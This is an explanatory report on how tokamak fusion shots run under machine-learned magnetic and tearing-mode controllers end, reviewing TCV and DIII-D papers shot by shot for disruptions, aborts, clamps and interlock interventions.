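# Reported interventions, aborts and disruptions in learned-control tokamak shots

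## What can interrupt a tokamak shot under a learned controller?

A tokamak is a machine for nuclear fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to keep a very hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped vessel. Coils around the ring make a strong field along it. An electric current of a hundred thousand amperes or more through the plasma twists the field, which keeps the particles from drifting out. Other coils position and shape the plasma, and microwaves or beams of fast neutral atoms heat it. The plasma does not stay in position on its own, so computers adjust the coils thousands of times a second.

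Since 2021, several teams have given part of this work to software produced by machine learning. They have used it on TCV, a Swiss tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres tall; DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States; and KSTAR in South Korea. Their papers mostly report how closely the plasma followed its targets. Readers often have to piece together how the plasma ended, and what besides the learned software contributed to the ending, from a caption or a paragraph in the methods.

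### How a shot runs

Tokamaks like these run in pulses, called shots or discharges. During start-up, the machine forms the plasma and raises its current. The current stays steady during the flat-top and falls towards zero during the ramp-down. A learned controller usually takes over after the shot has begun. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on the TCV tokamak in which a conventional controller formed the plasma and a neural network took over at a preset moment, called the handover. In one shot, the handover came after 0.0872 seconds. Losing the plasma before the handover is not evidence about the network's performance.

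The ramp-down looks like the easy part and isn't. One reason is a rough upper limit on density, which physicists express through the Greenwald fraction:

$$f_{GW} = \frac{\bar{n}\,\pi a^2}{I_p}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average electron density (in units of $10^{20}$ per cubic metre), $a$ is the plasma's minor radius in metres and $I_p$ is its current in millions of amperes. The plasma tends to become unstable somewhere near $f_{GW} = 1$. If the current halves before any particles have left, the fraction doubles. Shrinking the plasma lowers it again, but shrinking too fast can set off other instabilities. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* that most disruptions in the recent record campaign on the European tokamak JET came during the ramp-down. Ramping down is also the standard response when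 a shot is going badly, so the plasma may already be in difficulty when this phase begins.

### Disruptions, and two ways into them

In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its confinement and dumps its energy and current into the machine. Eidietis (2021), in *Prospects for Disruption Handling in a Commercial Tokamak Fusion Reactor*, divides the event into stages. First, in the thermal quench, the plasma loses its heat, which can erode the surfaces it lands on. Then, in the current quench, the plasma current collapses and drives currents through the surrounding metal, putting it under large forces. Runaway electrons, which travel close to the speed of light, may take over part of the plasma current and melt whatever they hit.

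How bad a disruption is depends on the machine. Eidietis rates disruptions as acceptable on present research tokamaks but unacceptable on ITER, the much larger international experiment under construction in France. For a commercial power plant, he rules out even a gentle early shutdown. On TCV, DIII-D or KSTAR, a disruption mostly just spoils the shot, so experimenters can work close to the limits. A disruption with no intervention before it therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the protection failed, because the experimenters may not have asked for any protection.

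A vertical displacement event is the faster of the two types of interruption that matter most here. A plasma with a tall cross-section confines heat better than a round one, but it is vertically unstable, so a small drift up or down grows exponentially, as $e^{\gamma t}$, unless the coils correct it in time. Degrave and colleagues controlled a plasma whose growth rate $\gamma$ exceeded 1.4 kHz with a network that issued 10,000 commands a second, or about seven commands in the time the drift takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. When control fails, the plasma moves into the wall. Eidietis uses the term "vertical displacement event" only when vertical control is lost before the disruption. If the disruption comes first and the plasma then drifts, he calls it a vertically unstable disruption. The plasma's contact with the wall at the end of a shot is therefore not enough to tell which happened first.

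Tearing modes take longer. Magnetic field lines wind around the ring, and the safety factor, $q$, is the number of turns they make the long way round for each turn the short way. Where $q$ is a ratio of small whole numbers, such as 2, the lines close on themselves, and the plasma's electrical resistance allows them to break and rejoin into "islands". Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, call this tearing the main cause of disruptions. The islands normally rotate with the plasma, but an island that rotates slowly and lies near the wall can stop turning, or "lock". *Locked mode disruptions in DIII-D and application to ITER* (2022) describes the sequence in DIII-D as small tearing modes, a locked mode, the thermal quench and then the current quench. It attributes the thermal quench to a further instability that involves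 the resistance of the wall, and treats the locked mode only as the precursor.

A disruption can take a while to develop. In the DIII-D shot that Seo and colleagues use as their unstable reference, which ran under ordinary feedback, the disruption came half a second after the large tearing mode. Software can do a lot in that time, but a vertical displacement event may leave it less than a millisecond to act.

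### Where a neural network can sit

The plasma control system is the real-time software that reads the sensors and commands the coils, heating and gas. A conventional system starts from coil currents that engineers calculated beforehand and uses feedback loops to correct errors. On DIII-D, one loop reconstructs the plasma's outline and adjusts 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, and a separate loop for vertical position runs 20,000 times a second (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*).

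Control algorithms can be layered, with the slower ones on top. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three levels. The top level requests a total beam power to reach a goal, such as a certain plasma pressure. The middle level converts that request into on-off patterns for individual beams, and the bottom level calculates hardware commands such as voltages. The middle level can also refuse a request that exceeds its configured limits. A command from a network near the top can therefore change before it reaches the hardware without being described as an intervention.

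"Learned control" covers three quite different arrangements within this structure, and a disruption counts differently against each.

A *learned controller* here means a network that commands actuators during the shot. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out commands in a simulator and training strengthens those that earn a high score. These networks differ in how much of the plasma control they take over. The one on TCV commanded all 19 control coils after the handover and was responsible for vertical stability, so a vertical displacement event in that period can be attributed to it fairly clearly, unless something else failed, such as a power supply. Subbotin and colleagues replaced DIII-D's shape loop with a network but could leave the fast vertical loop running, so whether a vertical loss was the network's failure would depend on whether that loop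 was on. The network of Seo and colleagues chose only the total beam power and the plasma's triangularity, which is one feature of its shape. Conventional software controlled everything else, so the network had no way to recover the plasma current if it failed.

In the second arrangement, a learned model makes an estimate and a conventional controller determines the response. Rothstein and colleagues describe a network that estimates the probability of a tearing mode. When the estimate rises above 10%, a fixed rule turns the first microwave source towards the $q = 2$ surface, and above 20% it turns the second source there too. If the plasma still disrupts, the model may have missed the mode, the thresholds may have been too high, or the mirrors that steer the microwaves may have turned too slowly. Only the first is a failure of the learned model. Nor does a successful shot necessarily show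 that the model predicted well, because a fast actuator can compensate for a mediocre prediction.

A *learned trajectory* uses no network during the shot. Wang and colleagues trained a model on past TCV ramp-downs, used reinforcement learning with that model to find a good plan, and programmed the plan by hand into the control system. Conventional controllers then followed it, so a disruption tests both the plan and how well the controllers followed it. In TCV shot 81751, the plan itself was tolerable, but the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the planned one. The vertical growth rate rose about tenfold, and the shot ended in a vertical displacement event. The team responded by adding such errors to the training and looking for a plan that could tolerate them. This seems more useful than blaming the conventional controllers for the error in the gap, though a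 count of disruptions alone supports either reading.

### What can step in

Several systems can alter, refuse or cut short what the learned software requests. In rough order from mild to drastic:

- A clamp keeps a command between a fixed minimum and maximum. In DIII-D shot 193277 the controller tried to cut the beam power further, and a preset lower bound prevented it, as Seo and colleagues report.
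- An inhibit stops a controller from issuing commands. In the DIII-D framework of Rothstein and colleagues, a controller computes no command while one of its inputs carries an error.
- A fallback is a simpler controller or preset shutdown that takes over. Degrave and colleagues recommend one, or an interlock, for any tokamak that cannot tolerate certain kinds of disruption.
- A supervisory shutdown ends the shot early but under control. On NSTX-U, a tokamak at Princeton, software detected vertical motion and began the ramp-down ahead of schedule, and Gerhardt (2016), in *Shutdown Handler and Non-Inductive Current Calculations*, shows a slow upward drift with no disruption.
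- Disruption mitigation softens a disruption that nothing can now prevent. The system in ITER's *Disruption mitigation* will fire frozen hydrogen and neon into the plasma as a spray of fragments, within milliseconds of detection.
- A hardware interlock protects the machine whatever becomes of the plasma. NSTX-U has one for its coils, and Gerhardt (2014), in *NSTX-U DCPS, PCS, and Shutdown Handler*, proposes soft shutdowns that would end a shot before it trips.
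- An operator can decide against a shot or a setting. At DIII-D, Rothstein and colleagues note, a physics operator might tell an experimenter that a scenario is out of reach.

The steps are ordered by how much each one overrides, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The clamp in shot 193277 is the mildest kind of intervention, but Seo and colleagues blame it for the failure to avoid the tearing mode that ended the shot. Placing the operator last is also a little artificial, because a person can intervene at any level. A person can hardly do so within milliseconds, though, so when shots last a few seconds, most human decisions are probably made between shots.

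Supervisory layers can intervene in many ways short of a shutdown. Eidietis, Sammuli and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing a finite-state off-normal and fault response system for robust disruption avoidance*, describe a DIII-D shot in which a supervisory layer used microwaves against a tearing mode and switched them off when the plasma grew too dense. It then controlled the resulting locked mode with a rotating magnetic field and brought the plasma to a safe ramp-down, all without human intervention. The shot included at least three responses but no disruption, so a table that records only disruptions would show nothing unusual.

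Early shutdowns can also cause shots to be counted as aborts (deliberate early ends) instead of disruptions. In *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D*, Barr, Sammuli and colleagues (2021) estimate that rapid shutdowns after large tearing or locked modes helped to avoid 32 potential disruptions in the 2019–20 campaign. A log can record the aborts, but the 32 is a judgement about what would have happened without them. An abort may still end in a disruption. When the team shut down plasmas after locked modes, more than half of those resting against the wall reached a low current before any disruption. Most of those in the usual shape, held clear of the wall, disrupted while much of the current was still flowing.

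Barr (2020) gives design targets under which drastic interventions should eventually be rare. Continuous control should prevent more than 99% of disruptions, and temporary retreats to lower performance should prevent fewer than 0.9%. Emergency shutdowns should account for less than 0.09%, and mitigation for less than 0.01%. No machine-learning experiment has nearly enough shots to test these targets.

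### How to count a shot

A fair comparison between papers needs the same five entries for every shot. The right-hand column lists them for the TCV shot with the misplaced gap.

| Entry | What it records | TCV shot 81751 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end | Where the team meant the plasma to stop | Ramp-down to 40 kA and 0.5 kJ of stored energy |
| Actual end | Planned end, abort or disruption, and in which phase | Disruption in the ramp-down, after a vertical displacement event |
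| Intervention | Any step from the list above that changed or replaced the learned command | None reported |
| Stated cause | The authors' own explanation | Growth rate very sensitive to small errors in the inner gap |
| Denominator | The group of shots the case belongs to | Nine shots in the ramp-down experiment |

A shot with no reported interventions may still have had one, because a clamp can act for a few milliseconds without anyone thinking it worth reporting. Only the machine's logs would show it. When a shot follows a learned trajectory but no learned controller is running, an intervention means that something made the shot depart from the programmed plan.

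This report gives the cause of each interruption as the source paper states it, because outsiders can rarely check it. It still helps to separate plasma problems from equipment failures, as DIII-D's supervisory layer does. *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal and Fault Response System for Robust Tokamak Operation* calls a plasma event such as a tearing mode "off-normal" and a hardware failure a "fault". The loss of a heating beam is a fault, and a controller whose plasma disrupts after one has failed in a different way from a controller that drove a healthy machine over a stability limit.

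The choice of denominator is the main way an interruption rate can mislead. The denominator can be all the shots a team attempted, the shots that reached handover, or only the shots that the paper shows. Counting the shots that reached handover is fairest to a learned controller, because it leaves out problems that began earlier. In the session of Seo and colleagues, for instance, some plasmas developed a tearing mode before the network had started. A learned trajectory has no handover, so the nearest equivalent is the moment when the learned part of the plan begins. Counting all attempted shots is fairest to a machine owner, who pays for every shot. Neither rate can be calculated from a paper that shows only selected shots.

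A small change in which shots are counted can change the result. Wang and colleagues used two of their nine shots to track down an old software error. The plasma current at the end of the shot was significantly lower than in the earlier comparison shots only when those two were excluded.

In reinforcement learning, a "termination" is a rule that stops a simulated episode. Degrave and colleagues stopped the simulator when a run broke limits on quantities such as coil current, and gave the network a large penalty. Subbotin and colleagues stopped an episode when the plasma's shape strayed more than 16 centimetres from its target. These events happened only in simulation, so none of them is an abort. Wang and colleagues, however, use "termination" for the end of a real plasma, good or bad. Degrave and colleagues trained their controllers to avoid terminations that stood for disruption criteria,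 but warn that this does not guarantee the controllers will avoid disruptions on a real machine.

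## What do the TCV papers on learned magnetic control report?

Three papers published between 2022 and 2026 describe TCV shots in which a neural network helped control the magnetic field. Together they cover at least sixteen such shots and report a disruption in two. In one, the network lost vertical control of the plasma. In the other, the machine's protection system switched off hardware during a planned shutdown. None of the papers gives the number of shots attempted. For most of the sixteen, they report how closely the plasma followed its targets but not how the shot ended.

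### One network for all the coils

Degrave and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced the usual separate control loops for the plasma's position, current and shape with a single neural network. The network ran 10,000 times a second. Each time, it took in 92 magnetic and coil-current measurements and the targets for that moment, and set a voltage for each of the 19 coils. It had to be small because TCV's computer had only 50 microseconds per cycle to run it. A larger network, called a critic, estimated how much reward a command would eventually bring, but it was used only during training.

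The team trained the network in a simulator that combines the balance of forces in the plasma with the circuit equations of the coils and the vessel. For each simulated run with a single plasma, the team drew new values from ranges seen in past experiments for the plasma's resistance, its pressure and how sharply its current peaked in the middle. The network did not receive these values, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range. It then ran on TCV with no further tuning.

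The simulator assumes the plasma is identical all the way around the ring. Tearing modes break that symmetry, so they could not occur in simulation, and the network could not learn to avoid them in training. Training could cover vertical stability and coil-current limits. The absence of tearing modes from the simulator gives some support to the team's warning about disruptions on a real machine. Some simulated failures also have no counterpart on the machine. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the equation solver's failure to converge as one reason for stopping a run.

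### The demonstrations of 2022

The table gives the root-mean-square differences between target and result for the demonstrations. An X-point is where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, and a "snowflake" has two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall. H-mode is a state in which the plasma holds its heat better.

| Demonstration | What the network did | Error in current | Error in shape |
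|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Raised the current from 110 to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm, formed an X-point, then lowered the current to 70 kA | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| High elongation | Held a plasma 1.9 times as tall as it was wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape | Held the shape while neutral beams heated the plasma into H-mode | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | Formed a cross-section like a reversed D | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
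| Snowflake | Brought two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |
| Droplets | Held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 ms | – | – |

Each plasma must have lasted at least as long as the reported control. In the basic test, the paper gives errors from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, and the last task was to reduce the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. The paper reports that all the tasks succeeded, but it does not follow the remaining 70 kA to zero. For the elongated, negative-triangularity and snowflake plasmas, it gives the shapes and errors but not how the shots ended. The droplets lasted for the whole control window, which was also the length of the simulated runs used to train that network. None of this suggests that the team lost a plasma, but these shots can only be recorded as "no disruption reported".

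Before the heated ITER-like shot, 70600, the team ran shot 70599 with the same network and targets but without beams. The network performed similarly in both shots until the beams came on at 0.65 seconds in shot 70600. This comparison is a simple and useful test of repeatability because it separates the network's own variability from the effect of heating.

TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues added a penalty for currents near zero, and the trained network then crossed zero quickly with a high voltage. In other shots, the network used shaping coils to mimic one of the two ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current as a transformer does. This put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team rewarded later networks for keeping the two ohmic currents close together.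 The team dealt with both problems by changing the training, and they mention no protection system that intervened.

The TCV papers do not describe what protection TCV had running, and their advice on fallbacks and interlocks is for machines less tolerant than TCV. A conventional controller still has to form the plasma, so even the most complete replacement of conventional control in these papers covers only part of a shot.

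The supplementary files contain the experimental data behind the figures and code for the targets, rewards and terminations, but not the total number of attempts. That number was presumably modest because machine time is scarce. According to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, a TCV plasma lasts up to three seconds, the machine then needs 15 minutes before the next attempt, and several research groups often share it.

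The droplets are weak evidence that a learned controller is necessary, although they attracted attention as a new kind of plasma. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably stabilise droplets, but with much more engineering. In *First Achievement of Stationary Doublet Plasmas in the TCV Tokamak*, Heiss, Felici and colleagues have since reported holding a doublet, a related configuration with two lobes inside a shared outer layer of plasma, for up to two seconds, ten times as long as the droplets. Their controller corrects estimated errors in the boundary's position at a set of points, and they do not describe it as learned. They credit the advance to a better simulator, which let them test the control extensively before each shot.

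### Three shots from the development work

The published demonstrations followed a longer period of development. Brendan Tracey's slides for a late 2023 workshop talk, given on behalf of the same team, show three shots that the papers do not discuss. Under the goal "Keep the plasma alive", shot 66308 is captioned "0.024s real time" and shot 66725 is captioned "0.55s real time". A later slide shows shot 70361, also with 0.55 seconds, as an example of stabilising the plasma's position.

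The slides never explain the "real time" caption. The first two pictures may show a plasma that died in 24 milliseconds and then one that survived, and the heading supports that reading. But if the pictures were slowed-down video clips, "real time" may mean how much of the shot each clip covers, and a clip can be short for reasons other than the plasma dying.

The earliest published handover to the network is 87 milliseconds into the shot. If the 24 milliseconds in the caption ran from the start of the plasma, the network would not yet have been in control, unless the team used a much earlier handover during development. If the plasma was lost under the network's control, the 24 milliseconds probably ran from the handover. Shot 66308 is a possible early loss and should stay out of any count until someone publishes its data.

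Tracey reported that moving from the simulator to the machine "mostly just worked!", but noted on the same slide that the team had to revise the reward to achieve stability and upgrade the simulator before it got a successful controller. Felici also mentions trial and error with the reward, which ended with one function that worked for most cases. Some controllers evidently failed, but neither set of slides shows how many failed on TCV and how many failed only in simulation. The shot numbers can't be used to work this out, because the more than 4,400 between 66308 and the snowflake shot 70755 include the experiments of every group that uses the machine.

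### Four more shots and a disruption

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) aimed to make the networks more accurate and faster to train. They describe four new shots and compare them with two older ones.

In two of the new shots, the task was to hold a nearly round plasma still. The conventional controller handed over at 0.45 seconds, and the network then had to maintain the current and shape for one second. Both networks were trained with an updated version of the earlier set-up, but one also had a stricter reward. The standard reward gave the maximum score for any shape error below 5 millimetres, while the strict one gave it only for zero error. The table shows the average shape errors.

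| Network | In simulation | On TCV | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm | 70362 |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm | 77621 |
| Updated training, strict reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm | 77501 |

The strict reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on the machine. In shot 77501, the error started low and grew during the shot. Tracey and colleagues suspect that small differences in the coil currents and other quantities accumulated because the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. With only one shot per network, the larger error could also be ordinary variation. The team measured the error throughout the one-second hold and mentions no disruption in either shot, but does not describe the shutdowns.

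Shot 77620 tested a way to shorten training. A simulated run of the basic demonstration takes hours, so the team split it into three consecutive sections. Some copies of the simulator ran the full sequence, while each of the others ran only one section. This cut the training time from about 40 hours to about 10. But because the coil currents reset at the start of each section, a network might learn to drive the coils too hard without reaching the limit that would stop it in a continuous shot. Tracey and colleagues report that the real shot went as expected, with no visible sign of the joins between sections. The target sequence included a ramp-down of the current, so this account comes closest of the four to describing a normal ending.

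The remaining shot, 77505, disrupted through vertical instability. Its task was the snowflake, with a reward that put more weight on the exact positions of the X-points. The network took over at 0.45 seconds, formed the two X-points 34 cm apart, then brought them to 6.7 cm apart. The disruption occurred at 1.0278 seconds, 0.5778 seconds after the handover.

The "active" X-point is whichever of the two sets the boundary of the plasma. Tracey and colleagues write that the network seemed to have trouble keeping a consistent shape. The vertical oscillations grew, and the active X-point switched back and forth until the network lost control. When both X-points are close to setting the boundary, a small movement can switch it from one to the other. The shape then changes abruptly, and the coils have to respond. It is unclear whether the switching started the oscillations or the reverse.

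In Eidietis's terms, this was a vertical displacement event, because vertical control failed before the disruption. The network commanded every coil at the time, and Tracey and colleagues mention no equipment failure, so this loss of control can be attributed to the network more clearly than any other in the TCV papers. They also mention no clamp, fallback or mitigation system that acted, which is unsurprising on a machine like TCV.

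The paper presents the same shot as an improvement in accuracy. The average X-point error was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in shot 70755, the comparison shot from the 2022 work. Tracey and colleagues calculated this error only over the period when the network had the plasma under control, so the disruption does not affect it. The error in the overall shape was slightly larger than in shot 70755. The X-points came about equally close together in the older shot, and neither paper mentions a disruption in it. A single pair of shots cannot show that pursuing accuracy caused the disruption in the newer one.

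The size of the improvement is also in doubt. The text gives a reduction of 59.7%, but the values in the table yield

$$\frac{3.66 - 1.74}{3.66} \approx 0.52,$$

or about 52%. The figure of 59.7% may come from a slightly different time window. It may also be a slip: a comparison of the 1.74 cm with the earlier *simulated* error of 3.46 cm gives 49.7%, one digit away from the printed number. Either way, the X-point error roughly halved, and 52% is the figure that a reader can check.

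### A network behind a conventional controller

Recent TCV work has also used machine learning for tasks other than commanding coils, as in the ramp-down experiment covered in a later section. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) cites another example, a TCV test of a fast surrogate model for reconstructing the plasma's magnetic field.

Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, returned to real-time commands but gave the network a more limited role. The Grad-Shafranov equation describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic force on it. Solving it in the usual direction gives the plasma's shape for known coil currents. The inverse problem is to find the coil currents that produce a desired shape. Engineers normally solve it before the shot,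 so they have to guess how the current will be distributed inside the plasma, and a wrong guess produces the wrong shape.

The team trained a network to imitate an existing solver of the inverse problem, so that it could run during the shot with up-to-date estimates of the plasma's interior. The first version learned from about 360,000 solved examples and the later one from about 2.2 million. The control law for the shaping coils is

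$$I_s^{\text{target}} = \mathrm{IGS}_{nn}(s^{\text{target}}, \theta) - B_s^{\dagger} B_o I_o .$$

$s^{\text{target}}$ is the desired shape, $\theta$ stands for the estimates of the plasma's interior, and $\mathrm{IGS}_{nn}$ is the network, which returns the coil currents that should produce the shape. The second term corrects for the stray field, $B_o I_o$, created by the currents $I_o$ in the ohmic coils. $B_s^{\dagger}$ converts this field into the changes in shaping current that roughly cancel it.

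These targets then go to conventional controllers, which set the voltages and keep the plasma vertically stable. Wang, Mele and colleagues present this separation as an advantage over the earlier networks, because it leaves room for a layer of machine protection between the network and the hardware. It also makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. If the plasma drifts into the wall, the cause may be the network's target currents, the conventional controllers, or a conflict between them. The researchers acknowledge that such conflicts can occur, and recommend limiting how fast the network's targets may change.

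In shot 87970, the new controller became active at 0.175 seconds. Over the next 25 milliseconds, the system gradually shifted from the preprogrammed commands to the network's, so a failure in that interval would not be attributable to either controller alone.

Wang, Mele and colleagues name four shots run with the network and four run with other controllers for comparison. In shots 86708 and 86713, the network held a plasma with one X-point while neutral beams disturbed its pressure. The team calls both shots successful and reports an overall shape error of about 7 millimetres once the X-point had formed. In shot 89936, the network held a plasma with two X-points in an asymmetric shape. It balanced the X-points better than TCV's standard control but worse than a controller that, unlike the network, corrects shape errors directly. The team does not describe how these three shots ended.

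The four named shots are a selection from a larger group. Initial experiments ran into radial instabilities, which seemed connected with how the software modelled currents in the vessel wall. The later experiments worked after the team removed that part of the model, but the team never found the underlying cause. The paper does not report how many of these early runs there were or how they ended.

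Shot 87970 is the most informative of the four about protection because two layers of software acted on it. The first, a supervisory layer that the team had built for the experiment, monitored how much magnetic flux the ohmic coils had left to drive the plasma current. When the flux fell below a threshold, this layer gave the network new targets for an early ramp-down, and the current and elongation began to fall in a controlled way. This was an abort in the sense used here, triggered as a deliberate test.

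The planned ramp-down then reduced the plasma current fast enough to trip TCV's second layer of protection, a disruption interlock that detects sudden changes in that current. The interlock disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption in a plasma that had been ramping down normally. This is the only case in the three TCV papers of a protection system overriding a shot under learned control.

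Wang, Mele and colleagues argue that the disruption came from their controller's interaction with an older protection system, not from the controller itself. This is a convincing account of the physics, since the plasma was following its targets when the hardware went off. It is a less convincing reason to leave the shot out of the record, because the team's own software produced the ramp-down, and such an experiment partly tests whether a new controller can work with a machine's existing protection. The clearest entry would list a disruption during the ramp-down, with the interlock as its stated cause, separately from losses of control like the one in shot 77505.

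The authors propose either changing the interlock's thresholds to tolerate faster planned ramp-downs or coordinating these ramp-downs with the protection system in advance. The first is probably simpler, but a more tolerant interlock may react later to a real disruption. The second avoids that trade-off, provided the supervisory layer can share its plans before the current starts to fall.

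## What happened in the DIII-D tearing-avoidance session?

Seo and colleagues used a network on DIII-D to avoid tearing modes by adjusting the beam power and the triangularity, whereas the learned controllers on TCV controlled the plasma's position and shape. The paper describes four shots that the network controlled. Two reached the planned end of the flat-top. The other two disrupted, one after a clamp stopped the network from cutting the heating and the other after the plasma current went out of control.

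### A plasma that tends to disrupt

The team worked in the ITER baseline scenario, which reproduces on DIII-D some of the conditions in which ITER should release ten times as much fusion power as it receives in heating. The safety factor near the plasma's edge, $q_{95}$, is about 3, and the beams give the plasma little rotation. The low $q_{95}$ puts the $q = 2$ surface close to the wall. This and the slow rotation make islands likely to lock, so many of these shots disrupt. According to *Scenario optimization and instability monitoring to reach the Q=10 ITER mission*, plasma instabilities cause disruptions only in this scenario, while a hardware failure can disrupt any plasma.

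Physicists disagree about what starts the modes. Turco, Luce and colleagues (2018), in *The causes of the disruptive tearing instabilities of the ITER Baseline Scenario*, studied 200 such shots on DIII-D and linked the modes to the distribution of current in the outer part of the plasma. *Root Cause of Disruptive NTMs in DIII-D ITER Baseline Scenario Plasma* instead attributes most of the modes in low-torque plasmas to a flattening of the rotation profile, where neighbouring layers stop rotating at different speeds. It also reports that the modes start at random, at a constant average rate, so a plasma in this scenario can stay stable partly by luck.

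### How the network chose its commands

The controller depends on a separate model that uses the plasma's present state and a proposed set of commands to predict two quantities 25 milliseconds ahead. One is the normalised pressure, $\beta_N$, which is the plasma's pressure scaled by its size, magnetic field and current so that physicists can compare different plasmas. The other is the "tearability", $T$, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of a tearing mode. Rothstein, Abbate and colleagues (2024) report in *Stabilizing Tokamak Plasmas with ML-based Feedback Control* that the training data were 8,505 DIII-D shots from 2011 to 2022, with tearing modes in about 8% of the recorded moments.

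The control network received profiles of electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure, each with 33 values from the centre of the plasma to its edge. It returned a total beam power and a triangularity for the plasma's upper half, which measures how D-shaped that half is. The team kept the lower half's shape fixed because it determines where the plasma's exhaust meets the inner wall. Conventional software then calculated the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams, while holding $q_{95}$ near 3 and the beams' torque at or below 1 newton-metre.

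During training, the network tried to maximise this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $k$ sets how much risk the controller tolerates. If $k$ is 0.5 and $\beta_N$ is 2, a tearability of 0.49 earns a reward of 2, while 0.51 earns −0.01. Almost all of that drop comes from losing the pressure reward, because the penalty is tiny. A network trained this way should first keep the tearability below $k$ and then raise the pressure as far as it can.

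Each training step began with a set of profiles drawn at random from past experiments. The network issued one pair of commands, the prediction model calculated their effect 25 milliseconds later, and the network received its reward. Rothstein and colleagues call the resulting controller a "greedy bandit" because it maximizes only the next reward. Seo and colleagues describe it as less greedy than the controller in *Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance* (2020), which switched the beam power up or down according to its own estimate of the tearing risk. Both descriptions are fair. The older estimate was also a forecast over a given time window, but it didn't account for the commands the controller was about to issue. The newer network learned from the predicted effects of its own commands, but only 25 milliseconds ahead, which is too short for planning over a second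 or more.

The paper includes a simulated test as well as experiments on the machine. For 1,000 plasma states picked at random from the database, the network's commands lowered the predicted tearability in 98.6% of the unstable cases and raised the predicted pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. These percentages show that the network learned the behavior it was rewarded for, but they don't measure how often a real plasma survives, because the same prediction model was used to train the network and generate the test outcomes.

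### The shots the paper describes

| Shot | Control | During the shot | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, target $\beta_N = 1.7$ | Stable | No disruption |
| 193273 | Conventional, target $\beta_N = 2.3$ | Large tearing mode at 2.6 s | Disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, $k = 0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s, with beam power at its lower bound | Disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, $k = 0.5$ | Tearability just below 0.5 | Reached the end of the flat-top |
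| 193281 | Learned, $k = 0.7$ | Tearability around 0.7 after 3.5 s | Reached the end of the flat-top |
| 193282 | Learned, with added radio-frequency heating | Loss of current control at 3.1 s | Disruption before the end of the flat-top |

The two conventional shots serve as references. In its analysis after shot 193273, the team found that the model could have forecast the tearing mode 200 milliseconds before it appeared. Shot 193266 survived because its target pressure was lower. A learned controller therefore achieves little by surviving unless it also holds more pressure than 193266 did.

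Shot 193280 met that test. Its pressure, summed over time, exceeded that of 193266, and it reached the end of the flat-top. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues also report in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* that the magnetic signals show no tearing mode. These signals are better evidence of stability than the tearability curve, which the team calculated afterwards with the prediction model. A 10% error in the measured electron density changes the tearability by about 20%, enough to move a value just below the 0.5 threshold above it. In *Avoiding plasma instabilities with artificial intelligence*, Kolemen and Seo (2023) call the shot "marginally stable", which seems about right.

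The controller in 193281 was set to allow more risk. It raised the pressure more aggressively in the first 3.5 seconds, and the tearability then stayed around 0.7, but the plasma survived. Rothstein and colleagues call a low threshold "safer" and a high one "riskier", but the shot with the lowest of the three thresholds disrupted. Seo and colleagues conclude that a moderate threshold works best. The shots are consistent with that, but the team describes only one at each setting, and because the modes start partly at random, the ranking could easily have been different.

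### The lower bound in shot 193277

In shot 193277, the cautious controller kept the tearability below 0.2 until 5 seconds, almost two seconds past the time when the unstable reference shot disrupted. A large instability appeared suddenly at 5.5 seconds, and the plasma was lost. In the analysis after the shot, the prediction model could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The network had also commanded lower beam power, but the power was already at a preset lower bound.

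The team set that bound to keep the plasma in H-mode, which needs a steep rise in pressure just inside the plasma's edge. Eldon (2015), in *Investigation of peeling ballooning stability prior to transient outbursts*, explains that layers flowing at different speeds tear apart the turbulent eddies that would otherwise flatten that rise. If the heating falls too far, the plasma can drop back into L-mode, its ordinary state, and lose much of its pressure. The clamp was a sensible precaution for a high-performance experiment and was unrelated to the learned controller.

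The fixed minimum also had little to do with protecting the machine. A drop into L-mode would have spoiled the conditions the team wanted to study, whereas the disruption ended the plasma. When the two risks conflicted, the minimum prioritized keeping H-mode. A person who knew that a tearing mode was 300 milliseconds away might well have risked losing H-mode to avoid the disruption, but the fixed minimum did not allow that choice.

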